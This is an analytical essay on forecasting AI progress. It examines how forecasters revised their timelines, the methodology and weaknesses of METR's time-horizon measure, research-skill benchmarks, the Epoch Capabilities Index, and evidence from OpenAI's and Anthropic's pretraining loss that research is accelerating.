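When *AI 2027* was published, its forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year for key milestones, but their median dates were later. Several newspapers later compared 2027 with the medians from the project's December 2025 model, which overstated how much the forecasts had lengthened. Lifland lengthened his forecast during 2025 partly because he had corrected errors in the old model and METR had found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down. In early 2026, he and his fellow forecaster then shortened their forecasts after new coding agents did better than they had expected.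 By November, the project's forecasters put the chance that AI at this level would arrive before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

A good forecaster should revise in both directions, because a forecaster who can predict the next revision should already have made it. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland moved his median earlier five times in a row, from 2060 to 2031. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, five in the same direction would happen about one time in 16. He may have been reacting too slowly to evidence of fast progress, as AI researchers more broadly seem to have done.

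Other forecasters have had a similar experience over shorter periods. Greenblatt (2025) had thought it plausible that models would manage eight-hour tasks by August 2025, but they did not, as he discussed in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate on METR's measure, but without the large jumps he had considered possible, and he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. Several models in a row then exceeded his expectations, and he revised his estimate upward in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

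Cotra predicted on 14 January 2026 that the longest time horizon at 50% success would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would exceed 15. In February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra soon raised her forecast to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). She may well have overreacted to one noisy measurement, though METR's November figure of up to 27 hours comes from harder tasks and so cannot be used to determine which forecast was better.

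She was too cautious about mathematics, predicting that AI would probably still be unable to write a paper worthy of a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal by the end of 2026. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a paper signed by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026).

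The largest recent surprise was how much research sped up. In August 2026 Kokotajlo found that three ways of extrapolating to the Automated Coder gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, research reached the 1.7-fold speed-up that the group's August model had given a less than 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Early in the year, the same measure had stood at 17% of the scenario's prediction.

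Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. That range fits his private estimate, made earlier in 2026, that the labour uplift from AI was about 1.7, which under his usual assumptions about compute and software makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. He may have been nearly right, because METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration as low as 1.3 times and attributed only about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

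### How much to correct a new forecast

Complete lists of forecasts are a better guide than memorable ones, because people remember spectacular failures, such as Simon's, and forget the forecasts that came roughly true. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded all 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) drew on 111 questions that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. An earlier analysis of Metaculus questions on AI found weak signs that the crowd expected too much progress, whereas most people concluded from MATH that forecasters expected too little.

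A list of hits and misses without probabilities cannot show whether a forecaster was overconfident, because safe predictions raise the score. The score also depends on the grader's judgment. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an influential 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge, so the result depends mostly on what counts as on track.

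Many of the misses also had the same cause. Results on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad all depend on how good language models are, so anyone who underestimated those models in 2022 was bound to be wrong on all four. The tournament's four surprises are therefore closer to one independent surprise than to four. The same caution applies to Kokotajlo's three extrapolations because he chose the inputs to all of them, and the group acknowledged that their existing views might have unconsciously influenced those choices.

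Benchmarks are a biased sample of AI progress. Researchers publish a new one when current models fail it, and companies then train their models to do well on it, so scores often start low and climb quickly. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A low score on a new benchmark is therefore a reason to expect a steep rise, but not to assume that AI research as a whole will speed up to match. Near the top of the scale, forecasts can instead be too high, as they were for SWE-bench Verified, where some respondents expected scores to saturate on schedule.

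Recent trends are the best starting point for forecasts a year or two ahead. Across all the resolved questions in the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was substantially more accurate, but it did not beat the rule either. Forecasters must still choose which trend to extend, and LEAP's experts seem to have underestimated progress by using the older, slower one.

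The record supports a larger correction to low probabilities. Tripling the odds that superforecasters gave to the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament would raise their average from 9.7% to about 24%, almost exactly the experts' figure. It would also raise a 4% forecast to 11% and a 20% forecast to 43%. This adjustment seems reasonable for generalists who expect AI to progress as it did several years ago. It would be too large for forecasters who already rely on recent trends, since those who did so for 2025 needed almost no correction to their benchmark forecasts.

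Forecasts of research speed need wider ranges more than a shift up or down. The same few people expected too much progress in 2025 and too little in 2026, and they share data and often discuss each other's estimates. Their August model still deserves much less trust than before. For example, a reader might have been 80% confident in it and given the other 20% to a vaguer view that assigned a 30% chance to a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. If the speed-up is real, that reader's confidence in the model should fall to about 35%. It should fall by less if the reader doubts METR's measurement.

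## The length of tasks AI can complete, and tests of research skill

METR's time horizon is the trend that forecasters of AI research know best. The AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. It appeals to people partly because it expresses progress in hours of human work, which mean more to most people than test scores. But METR takes several steps to turn test results into hours, and critics have found a weakness in most of them.

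### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long people take to complete tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of a list of four files. One of the longer tasks, making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster, takes about eight hours.

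Skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 attempts at the tasks, spending 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average that one very slow attempt does little to change. METR had no human times for 21 of the tasks, so its researchers estimated them.

METR then runs an AI model on the same tasks several times each, with tools that let it write and execute code. A program scores the results, and each attempt counts as either a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the pass mark is roughly what a skilled person achieves. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

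chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon.

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks at each of three lengths and solves eight of the 30-minute tasks, five of the two-hour tasks and two of the eight-hour tasks. A curve with h = 2 hours and β = 1 passes through all three results, so the 50% horizon is two hours and the 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

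If the model had solved four of the eight-hour tasks instead of two, the best-fitting 50% horizon would rise to about 3.2 hours, but the 80% horizon would fall to about 21 minutes, even though the model did no worse on any task. The extra successes flatten the curve, so it drops below 80% at a shorter task length. Changing the outcome of two attempts out of thirty is therefore enough to change the main result by 60%.

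In METR's data, the 80% horizon was between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% horizon. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord examined a simpler curve, in which an agent runs the same risk of failing for each minute the task would take a human. That would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's gap is wider, probably because tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for AI.

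The results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, fit this explanation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that a company can get any given task of that length done by trying twice.

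### How fast the horizon has grown

Time horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 207 days (about seven months) over that period, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the growth rate than in any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise the estimates for all models together.

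METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table shows how many days the horizon took to double with each set of tasks.

| Models released | Original tasks | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 197 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

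METR did not retest the oldest models, so the 197-day figure uses their original scores.

Some of the faster growth in version 1.1 comes from new measurements of old models. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it considers the new set better overall.

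The larger set also narrowed the intervals, though they remained wide. METR had estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4.8 hours, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 21 hours. The new estimate was 5.3 hours, with an interval from 2.8 to 12 hours.

This set also soon became too easy for models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks used in the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. When a model solves nearly all the tasks, there are few failures to determine where the fitted curve lies. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Cotra explained on Planned Obsolescence. In May, METR published its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

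In the November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

The update's doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, is longer than the 89 days that version 1.1 gave for models since 2024, and nearly the same as the 109 days from the original tasks over that period. The time horizon estimates therefore show no further acceleration in 2026, even though METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled by October. The two findings may be compatible, because Anthropic's internal models are ahead of its public ones, and a line fitted to several years of data can hide a recent acceleration.

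### Errors in the human times

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, but it timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in version 1.1 and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. If the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon would move up or down by a factor of 2.3. If the same applies to the new tasks, a 27-hour horizon could be anything from 12 to 62 hours.

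METR also averages only the successful human attempts. The people who failed would presumably have needed longer, so the recorded times understate the tasks' difficulty. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount does not change their growth rate. ErnestScribbler describes one possible bias that could change the growth rate and that cannot be checked with the public data. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are. The horizons estimated for recent models would then be too short, and the true trend would be faster than the published one.

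Growth is also hard to compare at different points on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Using the 228 tasks and 26 AI models, they found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

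The length of tasks that models can complete rose from 3.5 minutes with GPT-4 in early 2023 to an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Models crossed the easy stretch of the scale in that period, so some of the apparent acceleration around 2024 may come from the scale itself. This does not explain growth since then, because all the leading models are now well past 30 minutes.

Better data on how long tasks take people would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. By the time METR finished, those tasks might also have become too easy for the models.

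*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a cheaper method, which uses AI models' performance on a task to predict how long it would take a person, so a new benchmark would not need its own human study. But the prediction can only be accurate where difficulty for AI rises with human time, and Nguyen and Fithian found a wide range where difficulty hardly rises.

### Tidy tasks and real projects

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that checks the answer. Companies can most easily train AI on this kind of work, so the tasks are likely to show AI at its best. Epoch AI makes a similar point about its own evidence of acceleration, which comes mainly from programming and mathematics.

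Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether resources are limited or the environment changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But they improved at a similar rate on both, so messiness seemed to lower the horizon more than it slowed its growth.

The people METR times also lack context, so they resemble new hires or freelancers more than employees who know the project. On a small set of real changes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and the AI's success rate was consistent with the contractors' times. If the same ratio applied to longer work, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to 1.5 to 5.4 hours of an experienced maintainer's time.

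Automatic scoring can also overstate how much of the work is usable. METR found that AI systems scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result than when a program did the scoring. In one METR study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench, for reasons such as breaking other code or ignoring a project's conventions. Some of those solutions might need only a small correction, which is still quicker than starting from scratch.

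Figures from inside companies show a larger gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how well the company's coding agents do the tasks employees give them. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run finished models.

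Naam extrapolated METR's trend to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models of September 2026. He found that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Together with the 46% success rate, OpenAI's 12 minutes implies a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, about eleven times as long. On METR's tasks, the 50% horizon was only four to six times the 80% horizon. Task length therefore predicts success less well in real work than on METR's tasks, because an agent at work may fail a short task for lack of information that everyone on the team knows.

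An 80% horizon is also a harsh measure of such work. METR checks that people can do its tasks, but an employee may ask an agent to fix a bug that can't be fixed or run an experiment that can't work. If more than a fifth of short requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would fail too often to have an 80% horizon.

Naam's stronger objection is that OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. This conflicts with Kwa and colleagues' finding that models improve as fast on messy tasks as on cleaner ones. Four months of data from one company are not enough to overturn a trend of several years, but another year of similar data would be hard to dismiss.

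### Tests of research skill

Some benchmarks test AI research more directly. In the table, the scores for MLE-bench and PaperBench date from their release.

| Test | Task | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (METR, 2024) | Improve code or models in seven open-ended research problems | 61 experts, usually with eight hours per problem | 1.13 at the end of 2025, where 1 matches a strong human solution |
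| MLE-bench (OpenAI, 2024) | Enter 75 past machine-learning competitions | The competitions' own leaderboards | At least a bronze medal in 17% |
| PaperBench (OpenAI, 2025) | Reproduce 20 research papers from scratch | Machine-learning PhDs scored 41% on three of the papers | 21% on all 20 papers, and 27% on the same three |
| Evaluation design (METR, 2026) | Design a new test of AI | METR researchers grade the designs | Around the pass mark |
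| Philosophical arguments (METR, 2026) | Grade the quality of arguments | People grade the same arguments | Below human level |

RE-Bench is now effectively saturated as a comparison with skilled people, but when METR introduced it, the result depended on the time allowed. With two hours, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, they scored twice as high as the agents. AI was good at finding quick improvements, while people were better at building on what they had learned.

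The early results on MLE-bench and PaperBench come from models with time horizons of under an hour, so they don't show what current models can do. The two tests also cover different amounts of the research process. MLE-bench uses competitions that supply the question, the data and the scoring rule, leaving only the method open. PaperBench asks an AI to reproduce a paper, so it must also turn an incomplete written description into working experiments. But it starts with an idea that is known to work, whereas a researcher on a new project has to choose an idea without knowing whether it will work.

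In its November update, METR tried to test some of this missing judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score the designs. METR's own staff design evaluations, and the faults in a poor design may not become clear until someone has spent weeks building it.

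METR's staff considered none of the AI designs useful, but the models had improved a good deal in a year. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design can probably meet the bar without being one METR would want to use, since the two results are otherwise hard to reconcile.

METR also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. The same skill may be useful in machine learning research, since a researcher who reviews a proposal must also judge an argument without an answer key. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. Such tasks have no agreed pass mark, and human graders often disagree.

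These results fit poorly with the rapid gains in research taste that *TasteVal* found. That study uses a fixed set of research choices, while METR asks for a complete piece of work. AI could be getting much better at choosing between options before it can produce good ones unaided. Asking for a complete piece of work is the better test for forecasting how much research AI can take over, though METR's version is still small and new.

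### Whether reinforcement learning explains the fast trend

*METR Time Horizons*, written soon after version 1.1 came out, predicts that the fast growth in time horizons since 2024 will slow in 2026 or 2027, probably returning to a doubling every seven months. It attributes the fast growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Companies had spent little on this stage before 2024, so they could increase that spending many times over without adding much to the total cost of training. Once it made up a sizeable share of their computing budgets, it could grow only as fast as the budgets did.

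A commenter on the essay thought the slowdown had already begun, because growth in the 80% horizon seemed to have returned to its older, slower rate after o3, although the 50% horizon was still rising quickly. Another commenter took this difference as a sign that noise had inflated the latest 50% estimates.

Later results contradicted the commenters. If o3's 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon, it was roughly 20 to 30 minutes. A year later, the early version of Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about three hours, which implies a doubling every four to five months.

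The November doubling time of 3.6 months also counts against a slowdown in 2026, but less than it seems to. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, and the best public models had one of 27 hours a year later. That fivefold gain means the horizon doubled about every five months, while doubling every 3.6 months would have produced a tenfold gain. The new tasks may be harder for their length, which would lower every model's horizon. But a slowdown in growth would produce the same numbers, and only scores for many older models on the new tasks could separate the two explanations.

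It is also unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed. Greenblatt had thought it might bring large jumps in 2025, but these did not come, and the doubling time shortened only from around 185 days in 2024 to 135. If its effects arrive gradually, they may also fade gradually, and a slowdown might not be visible until 2027.

The essay also allowed for the possibility that AI would speed up research inside the companies before the gains from reinforcement learning ran out. Its guess was that this would take a time horizon of about six months (around 1,000 working hours), and that such models would roughly double the speed of a company's R&D. METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled, with most of the increase probably due to AI, when public models had horizons of about a day. Anthropic's internal models were stronger, but their horizons are unlikely to have been nearly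 forty times as long. AI seems to have begun speeding up research well before it could complete long projects alone, perhaps because researchers can divide a project into short tasks and check each one.

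## Capability indices and pretraining loss

Models keep becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure, so forecasters also follow capability indices and pretraining loss, which stay useful for longer. Researchers can add harder benchmarks to an index as models master the old ones, and measuring pretraining loss requires no tasks. In 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times as fast as before, while the broad indices kept rising at close to their earlier pace.

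### How the ECI compares models that took different tests

Exam boards have long had to compare pupils who sat different papers, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) borrows their method. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, calculate the score a model should get on a benchmark from three numbers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which exam designers call ability. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its discrimination, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. Statisticians call this formula the two-parameter logistic model, after the benchmark's two parameters, D and α. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model one unit more capable scores 73% if α is 1 and 95% if α is 3. A benchmark with high discrimination separates closely matched models well, but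 models soon score close to 100% on it.

Models with scores on several benchmarks link them. Suppose there are three models, Ash, Birch and Cedar, and two benchmarks, both with α = 1. Only Birch has scores on both.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 73% | Not tested | 1 |
| Birch | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Cedar | Not tested | 73% | 4 |

If we set the easy benchmark's difficulty to 0, Ash's score puts Ash at 1 and Birch's score puts Birch at 2. Birch scored 27% on the hard benchmark, which puts that benchmark one unit above Birch, at 3. Cedar's 73% on the same benchmark then puts Cedar at 4. Ash and Cedar took no test in common, but we now know that they are three units apart.

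In practice α is unknown too, so one model tested on two benchmarks is not enough to link them. Epoch AI scores only models with results on at least four benchmarks. Ho and colleagues estimated all the values together by finding those that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Because the fit uses all the data, a new result can slightly shift the scores of older models.

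The method assumes that one number can describe a model. This assumption holds fairly well, but Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. AI R&D includes a lot of coding, so a company that concentrates on coding could speed up its own research by more than its models' ECI scores suggest.

### What a step on the scale is worth

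In theory, gains of the same size on the ECI are equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but they may not be equally useful. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Five points could therefore take a model from 15-minute to 30-minute tasks, or from 8-hour to 16-hour tasks, and a research team would care much more about the second gain.

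Linear growth in the index also means exponential growth in the time horizon. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, reports that Epoch AI puts the frontier trend at 16.6 points a year. At five points per doubling, the horizon would double every 3.6 months, the same as METR's November estimate.

That agreement may be less reassuring than it looks. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the equal steps come from assuming that scores follow a logistic curve. The curve treats a rise from 27% to 50% as equal to a rise from 73% to 88%, but another curve might fit the same scores and space the models differently. This has little effect on the overall picture, because just ranking the models gives nearly the same graph.

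A more serious problem is that researchers design benchmarks to separate the models of the day. If newer benchmarks cover a narrower range of real ability, scores on them rise faster even when models aren't improving any faster. The fit can correct for this only if every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, which the essay considers doubtful. METR also has to choose tasks that suit current models, so a change in the tests could have contributed to the 2024 acceleration on both measures. This makes the exact size of the speed-up doubtful, but it is a weaker reason to doubt that one happened, especially since companies changed how they train models at about the same time.

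### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A sufficiently flexible curve will fit almost any history. In its April 2026 test, Epoch AI therefore judged curves by how well they predicted later data. It used four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning problems. For each metric it compared eight candidates:

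- a straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
- a line with one bend, if the data justified it
- five curves that keep getting steeper, ranging from a mild logarithmic bend through quadratic, power-law and exponential growth to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date

Epoch AI used expanding-window validation, a series of forecasts made from past dates. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured the prediction error over the next six months. It then added one observation at a time, refitting and measuring again until the data ran out. A curve that is too flexible can fit the early data well, but it overshoots afterwards. Epoch AI also checked whether dropping a few observations would change which curve performed best. It prepared the data in four different ways, partly because frequent releases can look like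 fast progress.

Progress had clearly sped up on every metric except WeirdML. The two separate lines did best overall, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast as the others, but several of the steepening curves did nearly as well. The test therefore shows that progress became faster, but not whether it was still accelerating in 2026. That uncertainty matters a lot for a forecast to 2028, because the two lines imply a constant pace while the hyperbola implies a pace that grows without limit.

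On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions on which companies have not focused their reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

The test provides little evidence about why progress sped up. Within a few months, companies began to use more reinforcement learning, use more computation for each answer and train models to reason in text, so the data cannot separate the effects of these changes. The data also cannot show whether AI was speeding up research. AI could do little research in 2024, when the acceleration began, and the test ended before most of the events of 2026.

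*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of comments by a pseudonymous blogger, looks at companies separately and argues that the ECI's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, whose models then led the field. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled that year, while Anthropic's did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, so the frontier as a whole did not speed up twice. On this view, the doubling that METR found at Anthropic could be the same gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had made a year earlier.

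METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing research, but based this largely on evidence that outsiders cannot see. Public scores do not favour either explanation, because coding agents became useful at about the time Anthropic sped up. Pretraining loss may help to distinguish the two explanations, since reinforcement learning barely affects it.

### What pretraining loss measures

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains how to turn these probabilities into a loss. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a model gave 90%, 50% and 10% to three correct tokens, the negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is 1.03.

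Small changes in this average matter because they apply to every token. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 raises the typical probability of the correct token only from 40% to 47%, but over a passage of 100 tokens it makes the model about 3 million times (e^15) as likely to produce exactly the right text. The gains are also uneven, because many tokens, such as a closing bracket in a program, are already easy to predict, so most of the improvement has to come from the difficult ones. If a model already predicts nine tokens in ten perfectly, it can lower its average loss by 0.15 only by lowering the loss on the remaining tokens by 1.5, which makes the correct token about 4.5 times as likely.

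Predicting those tokens often requires some understanding of the text. A model can guess the next line of a program better if it has worked out what the program is for. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that other training methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. His colleagues have held this view for some time. Weights & Biases, which makes software for AI developers, reports that the team behind GPT-4.5 preferred loss to task-based benchmarks as a measure of progress. The team also thought that small improvements in loss could change a model's behaviour disproportionately.

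Some text is unpredictable even for a perfect model, so the loss has a minimum above zero, but nobody knows what it is. If the minimum on OpenAI's test data were 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the avoidable loss; if it were 0.3, about a quarter. Equal drops in loss, like equal steps in the ECI, therefore need not be equal gains in ability.

### OpenAI's loss since 2022

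On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published its base models' losses on code from its own software, which it had kept out of their training data. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Recent models are below 0.8, and Pachocki put the loss of one that had produced new mathematics at around 0.76. He expected further major capabilities to appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but he called that range an extrapolation and did not know which capabilities they would be.

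Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected lines to the losses of the 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as companies train larger models on more data, would have suggested a slowdown.

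The ratio of seven is sensitive to how one draws the lines. METR's range is four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The old trend was also very uneven. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, within about a year. It then hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The larger GPT-4.5 was an exception.

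Including the plateau, loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and autumn 2026, when it reached 0.76. That is less than twice METR's old trend and slower than the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so loss in late 2026 was not much lower than someone might have expected in 2023. Nearly all of the improvement came in one year, though, which was surprising.

Some of the pattern could come from the measurement. OpenAI began splitting text into longer tokens with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so unless OpenAI adjusted for this, the change would have hidden some progress in 2024. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its method again. The test set is also small, and Toby Ord worries that newer models do better on it simply because companies now train them on more code.

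Ivanov's results make Ord's explanation less likely. He measured the loss of 19 open-weight models on web text and miscellaneous text as well as code, and his main findings were nearly the same for all three. OpenAI's models could still differ from these, but only a large measurement error could produce a fall as steep as the one in 2026.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell so quickly

AI-assisted research is the explanation that matters most for forecasts, and it could produce better training methods, among other things. But Pachocki seems to expect the main effect in the future. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he wrote that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which he is unlikely to have written if he thought AI had already caused one.

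gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary account. It is widely believed that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and meanwhile its researchers kept finding improvements. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud appeared close to the bend in METR's graph. Once OpenAI could train large models successfully, it also had far more chips than its earlier runs had used, so it could scale up again quickly. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, which leaves enough time for another large run.

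In this account, loss falls because larger runs add training compute and because accumulated research makes software more efficient. A plot of OpenAI's loss against training compute, which Raschka would like to see, could separate the two causes. If the new models lie on the same curve as the old ones, larger runs are enough to explain the fall. If they lie well below it, OpenAI's methods have improved. The plot would not show whether people or AI found the better methods, or when.

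gw calls this the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, and that seems right for OpenAI. It accounts for the long plateau as well as the sudden fall, whereas AI-assisted research accounts only for the fall. The explanations are also compatible. AI may have helped engineers to fix the problems that had held up larger runs, in which case it sped up a release of progress that people had mostly already made.

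Anthropic's data provide a partial check on OpenAI's. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in response to Pachocki (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic tests its models on its own code, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, not the values. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that this difference may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

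That is roughly what gw's account predicts, since a company that never paused has less to catch up on. But a pause at OpenAI cannot explain a faster fall at Anthropic. If the change in Anthropic's curve is real, it is also evidence against nostalgebraist's suggestion that reinforcement learning alone explains the company's speed-up. Larger training runs remain a possible cause, although METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration in Anthropic's capabilities.

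### What loss leaves out

Kaplan objects to relying on loss mainly because it misses most of the gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and can make a model much better at solving problems without improving the base model's predictions. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, AECI. Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces, show a larger gap.

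| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

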